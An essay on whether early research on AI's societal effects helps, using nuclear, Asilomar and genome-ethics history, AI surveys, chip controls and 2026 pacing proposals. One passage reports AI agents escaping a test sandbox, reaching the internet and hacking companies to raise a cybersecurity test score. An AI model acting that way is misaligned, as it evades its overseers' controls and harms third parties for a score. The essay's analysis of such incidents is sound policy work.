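How to divide other star systems is a good question to leave until later. Almost all the resources anyone could use are outside the solar system, but by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would need about a decade to reach the nearest ten systems. If ten people spent five years on the question now, they would save the larger field of the future less than nine hours. Later researchers would also know more about who might live there and whether digital minds have moral claims.

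Research on how to divide the stars can safely wait only if nobody claims them in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first to arrive might keep them permanently. Forethought suggests a moratorium on interstellar travel until people know how to govern it, or until a fixed date such as 2100. A small team could work on the moratorium now and leave the question of division to its successors.

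Space nearer Earth may need attention sooner. In a paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and a 5% chance that it gives a decisive advantage over everyone else.

By contrast, people should decide soon what AI company staff ought to demand from their employers. Forethought proposes a coalition of machine learning researchers who would refuse to work for companies or government projects that crossed certain red lines, such as building AI that would help someone seize power. These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, and they will lose most of it once AI can do all of AI research. Before they can use it, somebody has to find out which red lines they would support and how to verify that a company has respected them. Forethought thinks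 the coalition could stay within competition law if its members made individual pledges.

Three months of research and six months of recruiting, starting now, would take until September 2027, only a few months before the end of 2027, when Todd thinks nearly full automation is plausible. Ord's median of 2038 leaves far more time, but waiting for AI to do the research could still be a mistake. If AI keeps lagging in strategy, as Forethought expects, it will be able to replace the staff before it can advise them well. The staff can still use today's models to compare the rules of past unions and draft the pledge.

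## What past attempts to prepare early achieved

The results of past attempts to prepare for dangerous technologies are some guide to what early research on AI might achieve. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, published two case studies by Katja Grace. One is about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s. The other is about a 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar, California.

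To find out whether preparing for AI was unrealistically ambitious, Grace talked to Alexander Berger, then at GiveWell, about what made such efforts look unpromising. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) lists six features of these efforts, drawn from that conversation. The danger is unlike earlier ones, few respected scientists worry about it, and the prediction behind it is complicated. The work is of little use if the prediction is wrong, people get little feedback on whether it is helping, and they start at least fifteen years ahead. A past success with all six features would be encouraging, but neither of these cases has all six.

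### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee in London, realised that an element that released two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and give off enormous amounts of energy. He patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. By 1936, according to AI Impacts, he had persuaded the British authorities to accept the patent and keep it secret.

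Szilárd did not know which element would work. He hoped beryllium would, but he was wrong, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms split until December 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein asks in the title of a post on his nuclear history blog, *Restricted Data*, whether Szilárd was a "visionary or crank", and an official who met Szilárd in 1935 could reasonably have thought either.

The purpose of Szilárd's patent is still unclear. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked how it was meant to help, noting that patents usually make inventions more public. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes the Szilárd study, leaves open whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and concludes that the patent did neither.

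Szilard did better in 1939, after the discovery of fission, when he persuaded many physicists to hold back sensitive results. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to withhold a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. According to MIRI, that paper led several world powers to start weapons programmes. Voluntary secrecy is fragile because everybody has to take part. If each of twenty laboratories independently has a 95% chance of withholding its results, the chance that all twenty do is 36%.

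Some of the secrecy held. In 1940 Szilárd got Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed their project. MIRI's summary says that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

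Leo Szilard is best known for the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but MIRI doubts that the committee caused American work to speed up later. Historians usually give more credit to a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. The United States would probably have built a bomb at about the same time without the letter.

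Szilárd made an extraordinarily good forecast but got very little from his eleven years' notice. He achieved nearly everything in the last six years, after other people had found the missing piece of physics. MIRI warns that nobody had independently checked its own conclusions. Ord (2022), who also studied the development of the bomb, compares that history to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert people to dangers but can't serve as a map.

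### Asilomar

The biologists who met at Asilomar had much less notice. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg had planned to put the result into living bacteria, but gave up the idea after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. The next year Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms, and the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. Baltimore (2022), who helped organise the Asilomar conference, recalls that the academy was slow to respond, so Berg phoned a few people and formed a committee himself.

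In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar and ended the moratorium. They recommended precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and listed some experiments that nobody should do yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

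All this took about three years from the first alarm, and it dealt with experiments that people could already do. David Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence for the value of research that starts decades ahead, but better evidence that scientists can agree to pause their work if their leaders are worried and can name the experiments to stop.

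The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so it is hard to know whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that the precautions halve the rate. This would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it would only delay the catastrophe by about a month. Scientists had also developed strains of *E. coli* that they thought could not survive outside a laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected.

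The clearest benefit of the recombinant DNA guidelines was a side effect. They forced people who had rushed in from other fields, with no training in handling microbes, to learn how. That training would have been worthwhile even if nobody had ever worried about recombinant DNA.

Critics mostly object to what the conference left out. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that participants looked only at experiments they were keen to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse. Many participants also wanted to avoid government regulation. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, is by one of the four non-scientists present, whose job was to explain how severe the penalties would be if an organism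 escaped and did harm. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had the opposite complaint. He signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and voted against the conference's final document.

The excluded topics are the ones most like research on society. Scientists later tried a similar process for stem cells, but it apparently failed because the dispute was not really about science. People working on AI still find the example attractive. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting whose organisers invoked 1975. They wanted to know whether AI companies could meet with governments and weapons experts before nuclear planners adopted the new models.

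### A fixed share for ethics

In 1988 Watson took charge of the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, and promised to spend some of the money on its ethical, legal and social implications. The resulting programme, ELSI, began in 1990 with about 3% of the budget. The NIH later raised its share to 5%, and Congress made that the legal minimum in 1993. The American part of the project cost around $2.7 billion, so 3–5% comes to roughly $80–135 million.

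ELSI researchers had about thirteen years before the project finished in 2003. They also knew what was coming and roughly when, which nobody knows about machine intelligence. They could easily foresee, for example, that an insurer might refuse to cover a healthy woman whose genes put her at high risk of breast cancer.

The money paid for hundreds of studies of genetic testing, privacy and consent, and it trained many of the people who now work on those subjects. In 1995 an ELSI working group joined a national breast cancer initiative in recommending limits on health insurers' use of genetic information. Similar recommendations on employment followed in 1997. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 imposes many of the recommended limits, and Francis Collins, who ran the NIH's genome institute, spent years lobbying for it.

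It is less clear how much the research contributed. Wisconsin had restricted genetic discrimination by health insurers as early as 1991, and many other states followed. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a federal bill in 1995. The Senate passed versions unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but the House leadership did not bring them to a vote. More research could not have shortened that delay. ELSI work probably influenced the law's contents and gave supporters something respectable to cite, but Congress might well have passed a similar law at about the same time without it.

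The law also matters less than its supporters hoped. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and two years later Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which gave most Americans broader protection from health insurers.

Critics have said since ELSI's first years that it had little influence on policy. In 1992 a House committee complained that the programme had no good way of turning studies into policy. Most of the money went to academics, who proposed their own topics and wrote for journals. The working group tried to give advice, but it ended in 1997. Genome scientists also controlled the budget of a programme that might have criticised their work. The fixed share protected the research from cuts but made nobody responsible for using the results. A government that set aside 5% of an AI budget in the same way should expect many papers, and would have to pay separately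 for people to draft rules.

### What the surveys of AI researchers recorded

AI's record is shorter, but some early forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do various tasks. The median answers were 2024 for translating text about as well as an amateur, 2026 for writing a good high-school essay and 2027 for driving a truck. Language models could do the first two by 2023. A company began running driverless trucks on a Texas highway in 2025, although hardly any freight travels that way yet.

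The respondents' forecasts for mathematics were much worse. They expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, and it did so about 25 years early. It is too early to judge their forecasts for retail sales (2031) and surgery (2053). On this thin evidence, researchers underestimated progress in work done entirely with text and symbols, but may not have underestimated progress in physical work.

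The median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. When the 2016 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was about 75 years later. The two questions should have had similar answers, so neither date deserves much trust on its own.

Somebody would have surveyed AI researchers anyway, and Ord was already citing one such survey in 2014. Fewer people would have repeated the same questions for years, so the repeated surveys were the ones worth starting early. Decisions that the surveys changed are harder to find. Jones used their estimates of extinction risk to argue for much higher spending on safety, but no government has adopted that proposal.

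### From a research agenda to chip controls

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of Grace's co-authors on the 2016 survey, did much to make AI governance a field. In 2018 he published a research agenda from a new programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. The programme became an independent centre in 2021. Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research arm, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington in 2019, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

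The Washington centre had the most traceable influence on policy. In 2020 and 2021 its researchers, including Saif Khan, argued that the United States and its allies controlled the hardest steps in making advanced chips and could use export controls to keep that advantage. Matheny and Khan later worked at the White House. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them.

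The government might have done something similar without the researchers. It had stopped Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers in 2015 and had cut off much of Huawei's chip supply by 2020. An administration worried about China was likely to look at AI chips sooner or later. The researchers more plausibly affected which products it restricted, and perhaps how soon. They were only about two years ahead of the decision, though a group of people who thought AI was important enough to study its supply chain had existed since much earlier.

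Other researchers wanted to regulate AI for safety through the computing power it uses. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

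A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If the computation needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need fewer than 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below both limits. Researchers knew this when they proposed thresholds and mostly defended them as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports since 2022. It tightened them in 2023, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip than before. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have also needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier controls restricted who could buy chips but left a gap for companies that rented them abroad.

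### What was ready in July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

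A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. More than 1,200 had signed within a day or so, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduces a count in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

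The letter is discouraging evidence about the previous twelve years of research. Its signatories, many of whom were in a good position to know, wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." But "lacks the tools" covers several things, and earlier work had made more progress on some than on others.

Outside evaluation was the furthest along. Policy researchers had been recommending independent audits of AI companies since at least 2020, and METR had spent several years testing new models. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan began with placing evaluators inside companies, with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has since started working with some. If nobody had already learned to do this work, Anthropic would have had to wait for people to learn it.

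In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, all of which researchers had discussed for years. The law would also set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly stronger model to work on the capabilities of future models. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait that could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

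The waiting period is a more recent idea. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had already written about it as "deployment lags" and built a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. As a result, Lifland (2026) could publish estimates of its effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* one day after Amodei's essay. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

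Anthropic has also postponed a large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Someone comparing six weeks with fourteen days would expect the postponement to have done more. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks this one is slightly too low. A legislator deciding what to regulate would still want to know the estimate, and building and exploring such a model takes more than a day.

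Others think the delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach extremely dangerous abilities, so six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. As with Grace's monthly escapes, the value of that time depends on whether anyone can use it to remove the danger. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a deal between the two countries is probably necessary.

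In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. AI companies had been writing policies of this form for themselves since 2023, partly at METR's suggestion, but applying the same limits to all companies is new. The suggested measure, perplexity, is improvised. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower perplexity.

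Researchers have used perplexity since the 1970s, but not to decide when a company must stop training. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and perplexity is usually an average over tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 910 on a logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their scores are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so on a simple comparison Anthropic's would look much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this problem. But OpenAI's chief scientist expects new abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, so small measurement errors could matter a great deal.

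The proposal is least detailed on enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Earlier work on computing power includes ways to check how much a country or company is using, and researchers had even drafted the text of an international agreement on superintelligence. But governments had not built the inspection systems that such an agreement would need. Researchers could prepare ideas for institutions early with few resources, but creating the institutions required money and legal authority they did not have.

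Early research may also have had an influence through the people who did it. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, when he was one of the friends behind Karnofsky's forecast, and several other senior signatories had long worked on safety. Some of them would therefore probably have pushed for a slower pace even without the July incident. But the incident also shook Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration. A large hack by a company's own AI would probably have started a debate at about the same time even if nobody had studied the subject, but with fewer worked-out proposals and hardly any experienced evaluators.

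Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger and called it decent "by the standards of 2024". If he is right, a decade of warnings had persuaded people at the companies to ask for preparations, but not to say publicly how bad many of them thought the risk was. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

### Failures that nobody recorded

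Early preparation looks more successful in the historical record than it was, because people write about successes and forget most failures. Suppose that 1,000 groups prepare early and 5% of them succeed. If historians notice 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they will know of 40 successes and about 48 failures. Early preparation will seem to work about 45% of the time instead of 5%.

Grace recognised a version of this problem in the Asilomar study. The main measures around the conference achieved their immediate aims, but she had picked them afterwards because they were important. Similarly, people remember Szilárd's story because nuclear weapons worked. If uranium had released slightly too few neutrons for a chain reaction, few people would remember him or his secret patent on a reaction in beryllium.

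One early attempt that failed began in 1986, when the engineer Eric Drexler and others started the Foresight Institute to prepare for machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. In 2000 the institute published safety guidelines for the technology, which has still not arrived, and the guidelines have had little use. The institute now funds work on AI safety, which seems to support Ord's advice to keep effort flexible.

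Bias can also make preparation look less useful than it was, because when it prevents a disaster, people may conclude that there was never any danger. Grace could not rule out that the biologists of 1975 were right to worry, given the evidence they had. But this bias can't explain every unsuccessful project, because most of them never changed what anyone did.

A fairer test would start from a list of projects made before their results were known. ELSI comes close, because its funding was set by formula and its grants are on record. Its modest influence on policy is probably more typical of early research than the influence of Szilárd's letter or Asilomar. For AI, the Future of Life Institute published such a list in 2015, when it chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications, including the $49,310 grant to AI Impacts. A researcher could now trace what came of all 37 and, if the institute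 still has the files, compare them with the applicants it turned down.

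## How early research can do harm

When early research fails, it usually wastes only its own budget, but it can also do wider harm, and the people running a project may not be able to tell for years which has happened.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20,

a fifth of what it would be worth if it were certain to help. If the bad outcome were merely useless, the project would still be worth 60. For the $100 million programme that would save 800 expected lives at $125,000 each, these odds of help and equal harm leave 160 lives at $625,000 each.

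Uncertainty about whether a project will help or harm is a more serious problem than uncertainty about how much it will help. A project that is equally likely to do 10 or 190 units of good is worth 100 on average, and it does some good even in the worse case. But if a project could do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, a modest error in the odds can change whether it is worth funding. If the chance of helping is really 45%, the project is worth −10 on average, and doubling its budget doubles the expected harm. Funding many such projects spreads the risk if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they all depend on the same mistaken idea, the whole field may do harm.

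Someone who could find out beforehand whether the project would help or harm, and cancel it if it would harm, would expect 60 units of good instead of 20. That knowledge is worth 40 units, twice the expected value of the project without it.

### Speeding up AI

Someone who reads that machine intelligence could be extremely powerful may decide to build it. Suppose the transition is ten years away and a research programme makes preparation 10% faster. If its publicity also brings the transition forward by a year, society gets 9 × 1.1 = 9.9 years' worth of preparation instead of 10, so the programme has done slightly more harm than good.

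In his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Christiano was unsure of the net effect, partly because advanced AI might help with other threats to human survival. He was more confident that a funder worried about safety would reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its grants sped up AI, because the funder might make the whole field more careful.

Worries about safety helped bring about several leading companies. Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI in 2015, testified this year in his lawsuit against it that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, according to ABC News. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he traced the idea of a non-profit laboratory to conversations about AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that by 2018 Musk wanted to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared that another company would get there first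 and misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). Musk's own account suited his legal case, but Achiam's also shows how fear of AI can become a reason to develop it faster.

A critic writing in Salon (2024) makes a similar charge against Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries that the race to build AGI could cause human extinction. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and then in 2021 Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which added another competitor.

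No one knows how much sooner AI arrived as a result. DeepMind's founders were already trying to build AGI in 2010, and Google had the money to continue without rivals. Safety-minded founders and funders also brought in many of the people who now test models and call for a slower pace, much as Christiano hoped. But OpenAI and Anthropic now sell two of the most capable AI systems, so the speedup may have been large.

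Research on society carries less of this risk than technical work, since a paper on wages does not help anyone train a model. Such research can still attract investors to AI, especially if it predicts economic growth of 30% a year.

### Rivalry between states

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on where AI was heading. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence could pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He concludes that "the United States must win" and calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because each side would gain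 so much by breaking it.

Aschenbrenner argues that a large American lead would be safer, because a country that is two years ahead can pause for six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead, while a country that is two months ahead cannot. His critics also fear a close race, but they think that urging America to win makes one more likely. If his essay gained the United States three months but persuaded China to start a programme that gained it a year, the American lead would shrink by nine months.

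Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence. They warn that a race could end with America overtaken, with a war, or with nobody in control of the winning system. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's main plan for AI never mentions AGI and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Aschenbrenner would answer that Beijing will notice the stakes as AI improves, whatever Americans write, in which case keeping quiet would gain little.

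Talk of a race began before his essay. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later decided that this was a sales pitch. By 2018 Mark Zuckerberg was warning senators about Chinese competitors. But after ChatGPT appeared, officials in Washington took up ideas that researchers had discussed for years: that AGI might come soon, that it might come suddenly, and that whoever had it first might dominate everyone else. In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended that America race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

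Companies have also used the race to oppose regulation. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, almost any rule can look like a threat to the country's survival. Such rhetoric may do harm in China too. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that America's declared aim of "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safeguards at home.

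Aschenbrenner probably strengthened a story that companies and officials were already telling. Researchers who study the advantages of being first can expect others to use their findings to support the same story, so their papers should also explain how a race could leave both countries worse off.

### A date in the title

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate programming, but their median dates for AGI were 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland). An event can easily fail to happen in its most likely year. Kokotajlo later put the chance of top-expert AI by 2028, his most likely year for it, at 27%, which left about a 73% chance that it would not arrive by then.

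Suppose naming a year doubles the audience for a warning until the year passes, and halves it afterwards. Kokotajlo's odds give a 27% chance that the transition arrives before the year passes, so the expected audience when it arrives is 0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9 times what it would have been without a date.

Opponents dismissed such forecasts before the date had passed. In August 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", Fortune (2025) reported. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

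In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Several articles had compared 2027, the year they had previously thought most likely, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but counting from 2027 made the change look a year longer. The three admitted that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

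The critics now look premature. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also listed their errors, including a predicted Chinese national push that had not happened. That update shortened their forecasts only slightly, but their November update shortened them sharply, and 2027 has not yet begun. Ord still expects some people to dismiss the work if 2027 passes quietly, and in his essay for Forethought he worries that they will also dismiss everyone else who warned about AI.

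The scenario's precision was also useful, because its authors could check the numbers for accuracy, which nobody can do with a warning that AI will be important one day. They could have kept the numbers and chosen a different title.

### Rules written too early

A bad paper does little damage if people ignore it, but it can do lasting harm if it leads to a bad law, which may stay in force for decades. Suppose a legislature returns to a subject about once every ten years. A weak law on AI ownership of companies, passed in 2027 because researchers had a draft ready, could then keep a better one from passing until about 2037.

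A commenter on Forethought's essay expects work aimed at an early transition to do little harm if the transition comes late. That is plausible for most research, but less so for policies such as the chip export controls, which may have encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

One remedy is to write rules in general terms. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) takes this idea from the legal scholar Moses and gives the example of a rule telling developers to choose whichever design benefits society more. New technology would not make that rule obsolete, but an inspector would struggle to show that a company had broken it. A limit of 10^25 operations is much easier to enforce but goes out of date within a few years. A legislature could put the general duty in the law and require an agency to revise the limit every year.

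### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that warnings about superintelligence were a distraction from problems AI was already causing, such as racial bias in software used by courts. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Some critics add that the distraction benefits technology companies, since regulators who worry about distant risks may leave current products alone.

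Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

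Reading about threats to survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Reading about these threats did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants in every group considered those harms more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about threats to survival rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found no such drop.

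The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both present and distant risks, at least just after reading some headlines. They do not show how foundations divide their money or how legislators divide their time, both of which are limited. To test whether work on distant risks takes money and time away from present harms, someone would have to find out what the donors, researchers and officials involved would otherwise have done. Many of the donors might have given to malaria prevention instead, in which case their donations took nothing from work on present AI harms.

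Baum proposes that the two camps, which he calls presentists and futurists, stop arguing and work on what both want. He thinks the more important division is between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its scientific interest. Societalists in both camps could encourage AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. They could support technical research that applies to present and future systems, such as ways to prevent unintended harm. They could also get people who understand AI into government, where dealing with today's problems would give officials practice for later ones. Baum suggests leading with present issues because researchers and officials already care about them.

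Message tests support that last suggestion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than those about extinction.

Baum's truce would be easiest to keep in research on society, because a study of how displaced workers find new jobs is useful now and would still be useful in a transition. The truce would not settle funding disputes, such as whether to pay for audits of court software or research on the rights of digital minds. Baum's two new camps also leave out companies that build AI mainly for profit, which build most AI as of 2026.

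### Who pays and who gains

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that talk of existential risk serves the rich technologists who fund it. She thinks that by admitting that AI is dangerous, they make their plans to build it look responsible and protect those plans from deeper criticism. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports nearly the opposite accusation from Sacks, who cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and says that a few donors spent more than $1 billion to turn Americans against AI.

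Both accusations have some merit. A few donors paid for a large share of the work, and some of them owned shares in AI companies. But Sacks's evidence that they changed public opinion is weak. He cites polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents and only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about effective altruism, replied that Americans mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the fears those donors paid to spread. Hoes and Gilardi's results are consistent with this. Open Philanthropy said that it valued technological progress and supported non-partisan work to manage the risks. Sacks also has a financial interest, as a venture capitalist who has invested in AI companies.

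Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay appeared. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he gains if others share his forecast. He may simply have invested in what he believed, and his investment does not make the forecast less likely to be right. Transformer's article criticises Open Philanthropy's part in spreading the idea of a race, even though Open Philanthropy, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

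Funders can bias a field without influencing any results, because they choose which questions to pay for. Suppose ten honest researchers want to study the dangers of AI companies growing too powerful, and ten others want to study the dangers of regulating them too much. A foundation that holds AI shares funds two of the first group and eight of the second. Every paper may be sound, but an official who reads all ten will get a lopsided view of the dangers. Disclosing who funded each paper would not reveal this, because the unfunded studies were never written. A mix of funders with different interests would help more, though that is harder to arrange now that so much of the new money comes from AI shares.

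### Lowering the risk

Forecasters who give a probability for each period can make it harder for others to reduce a range to a single date. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A journalist could still write that AI will arrive in the next term, but readers could see that the forecast gave this a 35% chance.

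Researchers can also prefer findings that are useful in many scenarios. If the transition has a 60% chance of coming early and otherwise comes late, a policy that does 100 units of good in the early case and 100 units of harm in the late case has an expected value of 20 units. A policy that does 30 units of good in either case is better, with an expected value of 30. Training officials to understand AI is probably a policy of the second kind.

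Outside reviewers can catch some mistakes before they spread. Before *AI 2027* came out, five forecasters from FutureSearch studied its model and built their own versions. They expected AI to take longer to reach superhuman coding because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. The scenario's authors moved towards that view during 2025, then back in early 2026. The review left the date unsettled, but it showed readers that informed people disagreed about it.

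Even a fallible reviewer can be valuable when a project might do harm. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of helpful projects and stops 80% of harmful ones. With the original odds, a proposed project is then worth

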